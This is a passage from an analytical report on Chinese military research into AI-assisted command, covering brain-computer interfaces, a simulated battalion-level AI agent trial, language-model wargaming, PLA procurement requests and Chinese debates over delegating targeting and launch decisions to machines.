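With enough feedback from one commander, the software begins to model her preferences, like the program that learned her tolerance for casualties at the river. It could rank plans in the order she would, or estimate what she would want when she is asleep or out of contact. *Human-centered human-AI collaborative decision-making*, a civilian Chinese article, lists several obstacles to such modelling: human intentions are complex, preferences change over time, and the results can drift away from the values they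 should serve. A commander's preferences may well change during a campaign, for instance after her first heavy losses. Her choices can also differ from those she should make, and a program trained to predict them gets better at predicting even the ones she would later regret.

### Brain-computer interfaces

The closest proposed link between commander and machine is a brain-computer interface. *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a system that lets a brain and a computer communicate without speech, touch or the other senses. Its contact points sit on the skull or inside it. Many systems use electroencephalography (EEG), which records faint electrical activity through the scalp. Software learns which patterns of activity accompany an intention, such as turning left, and converts them into a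 command.

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then director of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, predicted that human-machine hybrid intelligence would be the highest form of future intelligence. Kania dates his remarks to 2016. In her earlier *Minds at War*, she takes the concept to include brain-computer interfaces. She cites NUDT scholars who wrote of a "combat brain" that would improve commanders' understanding and decisions by networking brains. Wu Haitao of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences imagined brain-to-brain systems that would connect perception, logistics, weapons and command. He admitted that the technology was far from mature but thought it would inevitably surpass existing information technology and weak AI.

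The experiments are much more modest. A team at NUDT had worked on these interfaces for more than twenty years when Kania wrote in January 2020, and its technology let people operate a robot, a vehicle or a computer with EEG signals. Research by Tong Li at the PLA's Information Engineering University had reportedly led to brain control of a drone or robot. Wang Changyong at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences studied both scalp recordings and implants in macaques. Researchers at Zhejiang University placed electrodes in a rat's brain and linked it to a person wearing a brain-computer interface, who steered the animal through a maze.

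In nearly all of these demonstrations, people use brain signals only to steer, as they would use a joystick. If an interface can reliably tell apart four intentions (left, right, forward and stop), each selection carries two bits of information. That is enough to drive a vehicle, but it is very little compared with an order to hold the southern bridge until dark and then withdraw by the eastern road, which a commander can speak in a few seconds. Steering a rat does send signals into a brain, but neither the person nor the animal shared a judgement with the other.

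Speed is also a weak argument for the interface. If the commander spends fourteen seconds thinking and one pressing a key, a perfect link from her brain to the machine saves one second. A link that helped her understand the situation faster would save more. The NUDT scholars were hoping for that, but the steering experiments do not demonstrate it.

Newer work has not closed this gap. Chinese researchers published further designs for brain-controlled vehicles in 2023 and 2024, one of which uses a controller that plans the vehicle's movement slightly ahead. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* also describes a method by Trende and colleagues that combines EEG with muscle signals to recognise when a driver means to turn. The method requires calibration for each individual and a cap with many electrodes, and its signals become much noisier in bright light or on a bumpy road, so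 it would be poorly suited to a command vehicle driving cross-country.

Claims about military use concern what might become possible. The Washington Times (2025), reporting on the Pentagon's annual report on China, wrote that mind control of remote machines "could" improve command networks and allow faster, more precise attacks. Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence firm, expects rapid Chinese progress in its report *Cognitive Warfare*, but found no public information that China fields working military interfaces. Landoni (2026), in *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited*, sees these ideas moving from the margins of PLA thinking towards the centre, with more institutions and public money behind them, but warns that speculative concepts do not amount to operational capabilities. None of these accounts describes an experiment in which a commander and a planning program reached a military decision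 through a brain link.

### When two answers are better than one

All these arrangements assume that a human and a machine decide better together than either would alone. A simple calculation shows when that is true. Suppose an officer and a program repeatedly judge whether a column will attack a bridge. The officer is right 80% of the time and the program 85%. Their errors are independent, so the officer is no more likely to be wrong when the program is wrong.

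Both are right in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of cases, and both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. At least one of them is therefore right in 97%, which looks like a strong argument for using both. But in the remaining 29% they disagree, and someone has to settle which answer to use. If the officer settles a share *s* of these disagreements correctly, the pair's accuracy is:

accuracy = 0.68 + 0.29 × *s*

The pair beats the program's 85% only if *s* exceeds 0.17 / 0.29, or about 59%. If she settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair scores 82.5%, and the brigade would do better to follow the program alone.

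She would also score 59% by always siding with the program, because it is right in 17 of every 29 disagreements. She can do better only by overruling the program and being right more than half the time when she does. To do that, she has to recognise the particular cases in which the program is wrong, which takes more than being a good judge of enemy columns.

Errors are rarely independent, though. Fog can hide the same vehicles from the drone and the scout, and a good decoy may fool both the officer and the program. Suppose each is as accurate as before, but they are wrong together in 10% of cases.

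| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 75 |
| Only the program right | 17 | 10 |
| Only the officer right | 12 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 10 |
| Best possible score for the pair | 97 | 90 |
| Disagreements she must settle correctly to beat the program | about 59% | about 67% |

The best possible score falls because discussion doesn't help when both give the same wrong answer. The threshold rises because the program is now right in 10 of the 15 disagreements. An officer who settles 70% of disagreements correctly raises the pair's score to 88.3% in the first case, but only to 85.5% in the second. The second score is half a percentage point higher than the program's alone, which may not justify waiting for her answer.

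This is a problem for fusion, because joining human and machine more closely tends to make their errors overlap. If the officer identifies the column from a display that the program has labelled, a wrong label means both are wrong. If the program learns from her feedback, it can also learn her mistakes. A perfect model of the commander would always produce the same decision she would, so it could not correct her errors.

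A closer connection can still be worthwhile if it makes the officer or the program considerably more accurate. Suppose a shared picture raised the officer's accuracy from 80% to 90%. The original pair, with its independent errors, would have to settle about 76% of its disagreements correctly to match her alone. Whether fusion helps depends on whether the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of independent errors, and that will differ from one task to another. Real planning is also more complicated than a yes-or-no question, since the officer and the program can propose different plans that are both bad.

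Zhu Ao, Liu Huashuo and colleagues (2025) approach the problem from psychology in *迈向人机共生时代* (Towards an era of human-machine symbiosis). They argue that people need to find a balance between trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little, and they treat the division of decision-making power as a separate problem. In the example, an officer who always trusts the program scores 85%, the same as the program, and one who never trusts it scores 80%, the same as she would alone. Having her write down her answer before she sees the program's could preserve some independence. But she would then need time to study the raw reports herself, and saving that time is much of the case for bringing AI into command.

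## Prototypes and trials of AI at the commander's side

Researchers can find out whether an officer and a program decide better together only by trying both on the same problem. A team at NUDT came close to this when it tested an AI agent for battalion commanders in a simulated amphibious assault. Bo Huang led the team, which published its results on 12 March 2026 in the Chinese journal Command Control and Simulation, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). In April the South China Morning Post reported the trial under the headline *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*. Other outlets retold the story, and they disagree about what the agent achieved.

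### An agent for the battalion commander

A battalion commander in an assault receives more reports than she can read, and the reports still omit some of the facts she most needs. The NUDT team designed its agent to find these gaps. The agent combines a large language model with live battlefield data and maps that change as units move. It uses these to identify and rank the "critical information requirements", the unknowns that will decide whether the mission succeeds. It also checks its suggestions against established military procedure, according to the Romanian news site Digi24 in *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* (China's military AI outperformed human commanders).

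The Peruvian newspaper La República, in *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) (China tests a military AI that makes combat decisions faster), describes one episode. As troops moved inland from the beach, the agent detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move. It compared the movement with military doctrine and found that nobody had reported the location of the enemy's reserves, which could have been waiting in ambush. Within seconds, the agent ranked this gap as a danger and chose reconnaissance units to look for the reserves.

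The accounts differ on whether the agent's last step was to assign the reconnaissance units, as La República reports, or to recommend sending them, as Digi24 reports. If it only recommended them, it was a decision-support system and a person still had to give the order, whereas assigning them would have been a small decision of its own, although only in a simulation. *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı* (China tested its AI commander in a Taiwan simulation), from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, also describes a recommendation. That makes a recommendation more likely, but the support is weak because the retellings probably go back to the same newspaper report.

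The comparison group was five military experts with an average of twelve years' service and a background in amphibious warfare research. According to La República, the agent outperformed both human operators and conventional software. With only five people in the group, one unusually slow officer would shift the average considerably. Neither La República nor CW Pakistan reports how many times the team ran the scenario or who decided which information was critical. They also give no figures for casualties or ground gained. The reported numbers measure speed and the handling of information, not whether the agent led to better decisions.

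### Two disputed figures

Nearly every account cites the figures 43% and 90%. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* gives yet another interpretation of them.

| Account | What the 43% describes | What the 90% describes |
|---|---|---|
| CW Pakistan | In the headline, the AI's speed against human commanders; in the text, the command team's speed against "before" | Recalling vital data under jamming |
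| La República | Improvement in the OODA loop | Recovering key data when communications fail |
| Digi24 | Both of CW Pakistan's comparisons | Recalling vital data under jamming |
| The Defense Post | The AI's speed against experienced commanders | Identifying relevant information |
| DonanımHaber | Reduction in the length of the OODA loop | Recalling critical information under jamming |

The difference in the second column determines whether the trial tested hybrid intelligence. If the command team acted 43% faster than before, the trial compared people with and without the agent, and the result measures how human and machine perform together. If the agent decided 43% faster than experienced commanders, the trial compared a machine with people and did not test their joint performance. CW Pakistan and Digi24 both give the first version when they describe the trial in detail, so it has slightly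 better support.

Even then, the size of the gain is unclear, because the 43% figure could mean that the agent made the cycle 43% shorter or that it made the work 43% faster. A cycle that took 100 minutes without the agent would take 57 minutes in the first case and about 70 (100 ÷ 1.43) in the second. La República also reports that the agent cut response time by almost half, which may be the same 43% figure restated.

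The meaning of the 90% figure may have been confused in translation. In machine learning, "recall" is the share of relevant items that a program finds. Suppose twenty unknowns matter in an assault, and the agent lists sixty, including eighteen of those twenty. Its recall is 18/20, or 90%. Its precision, the share of listed items that matter, is only 18/60, or 30%, and the commander has to read forty-two unimportant questions. A journalist unfamiliar with this usage could easily take "recall" to mean memory. But the team may in fact have tested memory, by checking how much earlier information the agent could still retrieve once jamming began. In that case, it is not surprising that the software retained more than the officers did.

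Both figures remain unsettled until someone sets out how the paper defines them. A dispute over another paper in the same journal is also a reason for caution. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post relied on that paper to report that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, whose Ernie model the report named, fell 11.5% in Hong Kong on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that no experiment on Ernie had taken place. The journal that published both papers belongs to a research institute of the state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation, which builds warships and civilian vessels.

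The evidence so far points to a working prototype and a trial in simulation, but does not establish that the agent has been deployed. According to CW Pakistan, the team has built the agent into a command information platform that can support battalion-level operations, and the paper suggests that it may be the first autonomous command tool in frontline use anywhere. But neither CW Pakistan nor La República names a unit that has the agent, and The Defense Post describes the Chinese as testing it.

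### An officer with no record

Digi24 and DonanımHaber both report that the researchers acknowledge a "cold start" problem, in which the agent has no point of reference for a commander who is new or whose earlier decisions were not recorded. The term comes from recommendation software, such as an online shop's, which has little basis for suggesting products to a customer who has never bought anything. Its use here implies that the agent normally uses a commander's past decisions to work out what she needs to know.

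La República describes the limitation slightly differently, as a difficulty with commanders who lack enough experience. But the agent would have as little data on an officer with twenty years' service whose exercises left no digital record as on a lieutenant. Either way, the agent would help newcomers least, although the PLA wants such software partly to make up for inexperienced officers.

None of these accounts explains how the agent uses the record. If it learns which questions a commander usually asks, it may rank those first and miss the ones she often forgets. The check against doctrine would counter this, since under doctrine every officer should ask where the reserves are. The agent would then have to balance the questions this commander usually asks against those any commander should ask. How the NUDT team struck that balance would help show whether the agent extends her thinking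 or corrects it.

The record of the commander's earlier decisions also brings the agent closest to an integrated decision system. The agent uses it to choose which unknowns reach her, and so influences her thinking before she weighs any options. Otherwise it works like a staff officer who points out a gap and suggests how to fill it, so it is best described as a decision-support system with one feature of the command brain.

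Its designers also acknowledge that the agent relies heavily on historical data, so it may perform poorly in situations without precedent. They built it for coastal operations and have yet to adapt it to cities or mountains. They are working on versions for smaller units and versions in which several agents coordinate. They are also working on making the system harder to disrupt by using blockchain, which keeps matching records on many computers.

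An article from NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes an expectation that AI decision-making will develop in phases. In the first, AI improves human decisions, for instance when a commander asks a language model about similar wars in history. In the second, the model takes part in the whole planning process and writes reconnaissance plans, firing plans and even complete operational plans from the commander's input. The NUDT agent falls somewhere between the two. It raises questions unprompted, but no account describes it writing a complete plan.

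### Language models in wargames

Chinese researchers have gone further towards complete plans in simulations, where a bad plan does no harm. Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026), in the Journal of System Simulation, built a planning system around DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It divides battlefield tasks into levels and coordinates them as the situation changes. A memory module keeps track of the decision process and fills in context that a question leaves out. For example, it might turn "Where are they now?" into a question about the armoured column last seen north of the river. The system first draws up an overall plan, then evaluates the original tasks and updates them as time passes.

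Liu and colleagues report that the model planned tasks and followed instructions well. This result covers only the model's performance, with no officer's for comparison. It also doesn't show whether a human took part, since instructions can come from a person or another program. If an officer gave the instructions and the model wrote the plans, this would be fairly advanced decision support, but if a simulation gave them, the decision would not be hybrid because no human contributed to it.

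Two similar projects appeared in 2025. *Decision technology based on large language model for wargame* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) was published in Acta Automatica Sinica, a Chinese journal on automation. *Command-agent* (Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), listed on a faculty page at Tsinghua University, a civilian institution, applied language models to both war simulation and command decisions. In both projects a language model has a role in making decisions, but it is unclear whether human players also had one. A paper on a military subject does not necessarily come from the military, so neither project counts as evidence of what the PLA itself has built.

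Aiwu Large Model+, a system dating from 2024, has a clear connection to the armed forces. Cui, Gao and colleagues, who describe it in *Aiwu Large Model+*, work at the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police in Xi'an. The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary internal security force that answers to the Central Military Commission but is separate from the PLA. Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, points out that Chinese sources use "large model" (大模型) loosely. Here it very probably means a language model, because the paper's keywords include prompt engineering, the craft of wording instructions for such models.

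Cui and colleagues claim as advantages that their system can interact with users through more than one medium and that it understands military language in particular tasks. They also extended it to coordinating and instructing crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The human gives instructions, which the system interprets and passes on. Although it was designed for "intelligent command", the system is a better way of operating equipment, close to the tool end of the range.

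The most ambitious system replaces the human commander altogether. *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (Chen, South China Morning Post, 2024) describes a "virtual commander" that scientists created at the Joint Operations College of the PLA's National Defense University in Shijiazhuang. It imitates a human commander's experience, patterns of thought, personality and flaws. The scientists gave it supreme command in large computer wargames involving every branch of the PLA. They keep it in the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. It is unclear from the article whether the system uses a language model.

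It was built because the PLA wants to test its plans for conflicts over places such as Taiwan and the South China Sea in many simulated campaigns. Those simulations need someone to respond when the unexpected happens, but senior commanders are few and have little time. According to *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a repost of the story on casawi.eu, real command authority at headquarters remains firmly with humans.

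No human works alongside the virtual commander, so it is neither a decision-support system nor one half of an integrated system. Its human-like mistakes suit its purpose because they can expose a poor plan that succeeds only under a perfect commander.

### What the PLA has asked to buy

Purchasing documents are a different kind of evidence, showing at least what a military wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected the requests with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese.

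The total of 9,000 requests covers everything from language models to virtual reality and smart manufacturing, and Probasco and colleagues deliberately did not count how many concerned decision support. The documents are all unclassified, and the PLA aimed them particularly at companies that had not supplied it before, so the collection could easily omit a major command system from an established arms maker.

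Some of the requests that concerned command were for software to help leaders follow world events. One was for a display of major international and domestic developments, and another was for predictions of where events of a certain type would lead. At least one was for software to help operational-level commanders plan their response to such events. In requests closer to the battlefield, the PLA sought a system to automatically match intelligence from several sources by the target's location, and a "collaborative tactical cloud" to connect fire support and reconnaissance across different forces.

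Most of this is ordinary decision support, however advanced the software. The targeting requests show the same pattern. Probasco and colleagues divide targeting into six steps, from finding a target to assessing the damage after a strike. Most of the requests concern the first three steps (finding, fixing and tracking), which belong to the observe and orient stages of the OODA loop. A few requests were for damage assessment. The choice of weapon and the attack itself received much less attention, at least in public documents.

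Two requests would change the commander's role more than the others. One was for a system that learns by trial and error and accepts "online feedback on human or agent scheduling", which could support the exchange between officer and machine that an integrated system needs. The other was for control of more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. An officer who gave each of 80 aircraft ten seconds of attention would need over thirteen minutes, so she would have to set goals for the group and leave the movements of individual aircraft to software.

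Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Such a schedule suits a prototype but is far too short to develop a major command system and train an army to use it. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withhold references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check their interpretation.

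The following month, the same three researchers made a stronger claim in *China's AI Arsenal*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, writing that the PLA "is delivering" on its AI ambitions (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026). Their example was swarms of drones that can identify and track targets and coordinate attacks. They also found requests that closely resemble the Pentagon's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an effort to link the command centres, troops and weapons of all the American services.

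For decision support, though, the essay mostly shows what the PLA wants and is developing. A request is not evidence that any company answered it, that the product worked or that a headquarters adopted it. Bresnick and colleagues cite the war in Ukraine as proof that developing a technology is different from using it effectively in battle. Recorded Future advises scepticism when companies report success, because anyone developing or selling AI tools for military intelligence has a reason to exaggerate how well they work.

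### AI in exercises and training

Evidence of use by troops is scarcer. Nouwens concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces, because reliable information is not systematically available. Integration could be either less or more advanced than public evidence suggests, as the PLA may have good reason to keep a system that works well secret.

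Defense One (2025), an American defence news site, reports that during an exercise the PLA used the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the state arms company Norinco, to dispatch drones, track targets and devise strike plans. The site links the system to a wider network that the PLA's Information Support Force is building to combine data from operational units. A system that devises strike plans takes on more of the decision than one that finds missing information, but it is still decision support if an officer approves each plan. Its use in an exercise does not show that combat units are regularly equipped with it.

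The structure of command may slow adoption even where the software works. Yi, a researcher at Schwarzman College quoted in Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), sees an unresolved tension between the decentralised decisions that AI-enabled operations require and the PLA's centralised command culture. The NUDT agent, for example, warns of the missing reserves within seconds, but if the battalion commander has to ask the brigade before moving her reconnaissance units, waiting for an answer uses up most of the time saved.

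*用好AI为战斗力赋能* (Using AI well to strengthen combat power), by Zhang Kejin, Li Bingfeng and Mao Zhipeng (PLA Daily, 16 October 2026), gives a more detailed account of AI in an actual unit. It describes how a brigade of the Rocket Force, the service that operates China's land-based missiles, used AI to upgrade its simulated training. The new system copies the positions of real troops and equipment into a digital battlefield as they move, and sets them against an "intelligent" computer-controlled opponent. It also analyses the results to show which team reacted slowly or coordinated badly, which instructors used to judge partly by impression.

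In the exercise the reporters watched, an unidentified aircraft approached the brigade's position at an altitude of 1,000 metres. Operators gathered the data on a screen, and the commander judged the threat and ordered his units to their highest level of readiness. Jamming failed to stop the aircraft, so a vehicle prepared to shoot it down. Software corrected the aim for wind, humidity and the target's movement. Fire-control computers were making such corrections long before people began writing about intelligentized warfare. The account does not describe AI proposing a decision to the commander at any point.

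In a short commentary printed with the article, Zhang Kejin urges soldiers to master AI and calls it a "new tool". Xu, Yang and Hu had used the word "tool" only for the command brain's predecessors.

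## Which decisions Chinese authors would hand to machines

Most of the software that Chinese researchers have tested, or that the PLA has asked to buy, advises an officer who still decides. But since at least 2016, Chinese authors have argued over delegation, which means letting a machine make a whole class of decisions without human approval for each one. Some would limit this mainly to fast defensive tasks, while one expects that machines might eventually make strategy with no human involved.

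### Authority by level of war

In the PLA Daily article of 18 April 2019 where they warned about slow human reactions in air defence, Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun also proposed a detailed scheme that sorts decisions by level of war. The tactical level covers single engagements, the campaign level a series of operations by large forces, and the strategic level the war as a whole. Iida summarises which decisions they would give the machine at each level.

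| Level | Decisions they name | Machine's authority | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Choosing targets and permitting attacks, in tasks such as air, missile and network defence | Command, with exceptions | Machines react far faster than people |
| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning tasks, choosing targets, allocating resources | Partial | It saves resources and speeds up decisions |
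| Strategy | Personnel, when to start and end combat, weapons that can cause mass casualties | Auxiliary only | People must keep final authority even if AI improves rapidly |

Yuan, Gao and Zhang make three exceptions at the tactical level. They want a human to command directly when a case is politically very sensitive, when the operation has a special objective, or when the environment is complex.

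Under this scheme, the air-defence battery's computer could launch the interceptor by itself on an ordinary day. "Partial" authority in a campaign is harder to picture because it could describe very different arrangements. At the river crossing, a program might assign the fuel trucks and engineers while the commander chooses the bridge, or it might draw up the whole plan and leave her a veto, which would give her much less to do.

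Target selection also appears in two rows. The same fuel depot may be a target for one battalion's guns and an item on the campaign's target list, so the machine would have full authority over selecting it in one case and partial authority in the other.

Engineers can measure reaction time and saved resources, two of the reasons in the table, so better machines could be given more authority in tactics and campaigns. The limit on strategy is a principle about who should decide, because it holds however good the machines become.

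### Chen Hanghui's speed argument

In March 2016, days after AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that combat will accelerate as AI and human-machine integration advance. His article, published on China Military Online on 18 March, predicted that combat will reach a "singularity", a point at which the human brain cannot keep up. People will then have to hand most decisions to intelligent machines, he wrote, and will mainly watch and occasionally step in. Human soldiers may ultimately leave the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it.

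Later works disagree about whose argument this was. Bariiev (2025), in *The Singularity Warfare*, quotes the passage at length and attributes it to "the Chinese MoD", the defence ministry, but his footnote cites Chen's signed article and gives Chen's college. Kania's 2017 essay and a 2017 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) cite the same article and refer only to "certain PLA thinkers". The argument was therefore Chen's own, and Bariiev offers no evidence that the ministry adopted it. Such mistakes are easy to make because official military websites also carry signed articles. Kania's link for Pang Hongliang's January 2016 PLA Daily article, for example, leads to the ministry's site.

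According to a PLA Daily article of 18 May 2021, one turn of the OODA loop took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict of 2020, drones that both found and struck targets brought the loop close to real time.

These numbers probably do not all measure the same thing. A drone that carries its own missile saves the time a scout would need to pass a target to an artillery unit, even if a human operator still presses the button. The series shows that armies can shorten the loop a great deal without removing the person, but it has little bearing on larger decisions. If a brigade needs four hours to cross a river, ten minutes of thought by its commander add about 4% to the operation's length.

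Chen's conclusion also assumes that no amount of preparation by software can make the human fast enough. In February 2019, Dong Jianmin shared Chen's worry about slow commanders but proposed only a support system that analyses the latest situation and prompts the commander to decide. Chen's argument is stronger for an interceptor with three seconds to launch. Dong's system is good enough for most of what a brigade headquarters does, since the commander usually has minutes or hours.

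### Li Minghai's three kinds of decision

Li Minghai had a different reason for expecting machines to take over decisions. He thought they would become able to make them. *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Wang and Dotson, 2019) identifies him as a senior colonel and deputy director of a centre on war and crisis response at the National Defense University. In PLA Daily in January 2019, he divided "intelligentized decisions" into three kinds, which Iida describes.

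In *human-machine* decisions, the two share the work. People make the high-level decisions that call for some artistry, and machines process the data.

In *cloud-brain* decisions, the hub that connects scattered units gathers information, combines their resources and is central to command and control. If a cyberattack damages the network, the cloud brain can quickly reconfigure it and keep making decisions. Li's description allows a role for people, but it is unclear whether they would approve the cloud brain's decisions or only receive them.

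People have no part in *neural-network* decisions. Li thought that if the technology kept advancing, AI might become more self-aware and able to make strategic decisions on its own. The name is confusing because Li meant something far more capable than the neural networks in ordinary image-recognition software.

This puts the machine in charge at the level where Yuan, Gao and Zhang would keep it in an auxiliary role. Both positions can be right, because Li was forecasting what machines might become able to do, while the other three were recommending what people should allow. Speed is a weak argument for Li's view, since leaders often have days to decide whether to end a war. He would have to show that a machine's strategic judgement was better than a person's, and wars are too few and too different to provide much of a test.

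The Washington Times (2019) presented Li's article as an outline of how the PLA "plans to deploy" AI, which gives one officer's theory too much official weight. It also dates the article to 19 January, while Iida gives 15 January. The Jamestown Foundation article *A Smarter Battlefield?* was more cautious, saying that even the cloud brain might be many decades away.

### Delegation to machines at the front

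Several authors approach the question by looking at weapons rather than headquarters. One is Li Fenglei, who worked at the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state company that builds missiles. In a 2018 article in the journal Unmanned Systems Technology, Li and three colleagues expected "machine-led warfare", in which people withdraw to the rear and machines do most of the fighting. People would still decide strategy and command campaigns. This division resembles that of Yuan, Gao and Zhang, except that it gives machines no explicit share of campaign command.

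Chai Shan described a more specific form of delegation in PLA Daily on 16 July 2019. In a swarm attack, algorithms control how unmanned craft organise themselves, adapt and communicate. Chai preferred swarms to expensive precision weapons for three reasons. They cost less than air-to-ground missiles, they can complete the task after losing some craft, and because they are dispersed they survive better and get through defences more easily. None of these reasons is that machines judge better than people. Swarms require delegation because an officer cannot tell each of several hundred craft how to fill the gap when its neighbour is shot down. The officer can still decide whether to launch the swarm and what it should attack.

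Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming would also give machines some of that choice. In PLA Daily on 6 December 2019, they expected future unmanned systems to search for targets, analyse what they find and tell friend from foe by themselves. Gao is probably the same Gao Dongming who co-wrote the scheme in April. If so, his two articles are fairly consistent, as both give machines the fast, low-level decisions.

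A PLA Daily article of 20 April 2023 would let an unmanned craft that fights beside a piloted one decide how to do a task, but not which task to do. People specify the task's starting state, its intended end state, and limits on what happens in between. The craft should keep formation and avoid threats by itself, and carry out the crew's orders "relatively autonomously". Even this was still largely an aim, because the article described the autonomy of current platforms as low.

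Delegation can also happen well before anyone considers firing. A PLA Daily article of 11 February 2020 contrasts informatized war, which has the "human in the loop", with intelligentized war, which has "data in the loop". Its author wanted machines to do most of the data cleaning, information search and pattern recognition, with people only assisting. As at the river crossing, the way software sorts reports can shape what the commander decides, but a general might approve this delegation without much thought because no weapon is involved.

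### The case for human primacy

Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces made the opposing case in PLA Daily on 30 April 2019, twelve days after Yuan, Gao and Zhang's scheme appeared. Wang argued that big data, deep learning and smart chips are products of human wisdom, and that machines cannot surpass human creativity, thought and flexibility. Wang concluded that people would therefore remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare", at the centre of the OODA loop.

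Machines are products of human wisdom, but that doesn't show that they cannot surpass it. People built AlphaGo, and it beat the best human players at Go. Wang's point about flexibility is better, because Go has fixed rules and an enemy can do things that appear in no training data. But flexibility doesn't help an officer who has no time to use it. Wang's argument is therefore a good objection to Li Minghai's strategic machine but hardly applies to the interceptor. The word "designers" also allows a compromise in which people write the rules for automatic launches and the machine applies them.

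A PLA Daily article of 7 May 2020 makes a stronger argument for restraint, because it does not depend on humans being superior to machines. Its author warned that human supervision, from the tactical to the strategic level, could weaken greatly or disappear, and that several AI systems on one battlefield can interfere with each other. States may adopt such systems anyway, because no great power dares to fall behind. The author compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off.

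The PLA's habits of command could instead favour delegating decisions to machines. Kania's 2017 essay describes a force that concentrates authority at the top and is reluctant to delegate to junior officers. Senior commanders sometimes bypass the chain of command to direct units themselves, a practice called "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥). Kania, writing as an outsider, conjectures that such an army might prefer to rely on AI rather than trust its subordinates' judgement. A general who won't let a lieutenant decide when to fire might accept software that headquarters configured and that behaves the same way in every battery.

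### Whether the range has narrowed

The Week (2025), an Indian magazine, reported on 4 January that an article in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, clearly favoured having humans plan and AI execute. The reasons resemble Wang Ronghui's: AI works within limits that its algorithms set in advance, and its responses often lack originality. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, adds that machines should analyse data and suggest actions while humans make the final decisions.

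These two formulas leave open how much authority machines would have. Machines that only make suggestions have no delegated authority, but machines that execute human plans may make thousands of small decisions along the way, perhaps including which vehicle in a column to hit. Li Fenglei could have accepted "humans plan and AI executes" in 2018 while expecting machines to do nearly all the fighting.

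Evidence about equipment is also inconclusive. GovExec (2025), the publisher of Defense One, wrote in March that Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System has autonomous capabilities that "blur the line between human oversight and machine execution". This American description of the product does not establish how much authority its Chinese designers wanted it to have. The 2026 accounts of the NUDT agent and the Rocket Force brigade contain no clear evidence of delegation.

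None of these later texts repeats Li Minghai's forecast of strategy without people, so the range of opinion on strategy may have narrowed. The sample is small, though, and an author who still agreed with Li might have reasons not to publish. There is no clear sign of narrowing on tactics, because the slogans of 2025 do not address whether a battery may fire by itself. Most of the authors would accept a rough compromise in which humans decide strategy and machines decide tactics, though Wang is the most likely to object. That compromise works only if someone can tell strategic decisions from tactical ones.

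### One missile and one ship

Suppose two navies face each other in a crisis and neither has fired. A Chinese coastal missile battery is tracking a foreign destroyer sixty kilometres away, and its software labels the ship hostile. Yuan, Gao and Zhang class choosing a target and permitting an attack as tactical decisions, which they would normally give to the machine. But they reserve the decision to start combat for people, and sinking the destroyer could start a war, so the launch fits both rows of the table.

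The exception for political sensitivity resolves this in theory by assigning the launch to a human, but a person or a machine must first recognise that the exception applies.

The software could choose which decisions to refer to an officer if engineers gave it a test for sensitive cases. Suppose it faces 1,000 launch decisions, 20 of them sensitive. If it recognises 95% of those, it refers 19 to the officer and decides one itself, and one may be enough to start a war. If it also wrongly refers 10% of the other 980, the officer receives 98 ordinary cases, so only 19 of her 117 cases are sensitive. Engineers can make the test stricter so that it misses fewer sensitive cases, but every extra referral loses some of the speed that justified delegation. The test would also need information that radar can't provide, such as that the two governments began talks an hour ago.

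The officer at the battery is a better candidate to decide whether to attack the destroyer, because she has time. The ship would need over an hour to cover the sixty kilometres at thirty knots, while a missile flying at one kilometre per second would need one minute. Speed is therefore a good reason to let a machine intercept the missile but not to let it attack the ship, although both decisions are tactical. Yuan, Gao and Zhang chose only defensive examples (air, missile and network defence), and their case would be stronger if they had limited it to defence.

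She may not feel that she has an hour, however, because waiting becomes dangerous if each side fears that the other's first salvo will destroy its launchers. The PLA Daily article of May 2020 describes a scenario in which AI quickly locks onto targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers, which leaves the opponent less time to respond and makes both sides more inclined to strike first. The demand for speed would then be greatest when a mistake would do the most harm.

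The political effect of a small strike is sometimes its purpose. On 18 March 2021, PLA Daily praised precision strikes as small blows that can subdue or deter an enemy. Strikes meant to deter are politically sensitive by design, so the exception would cover all of them.

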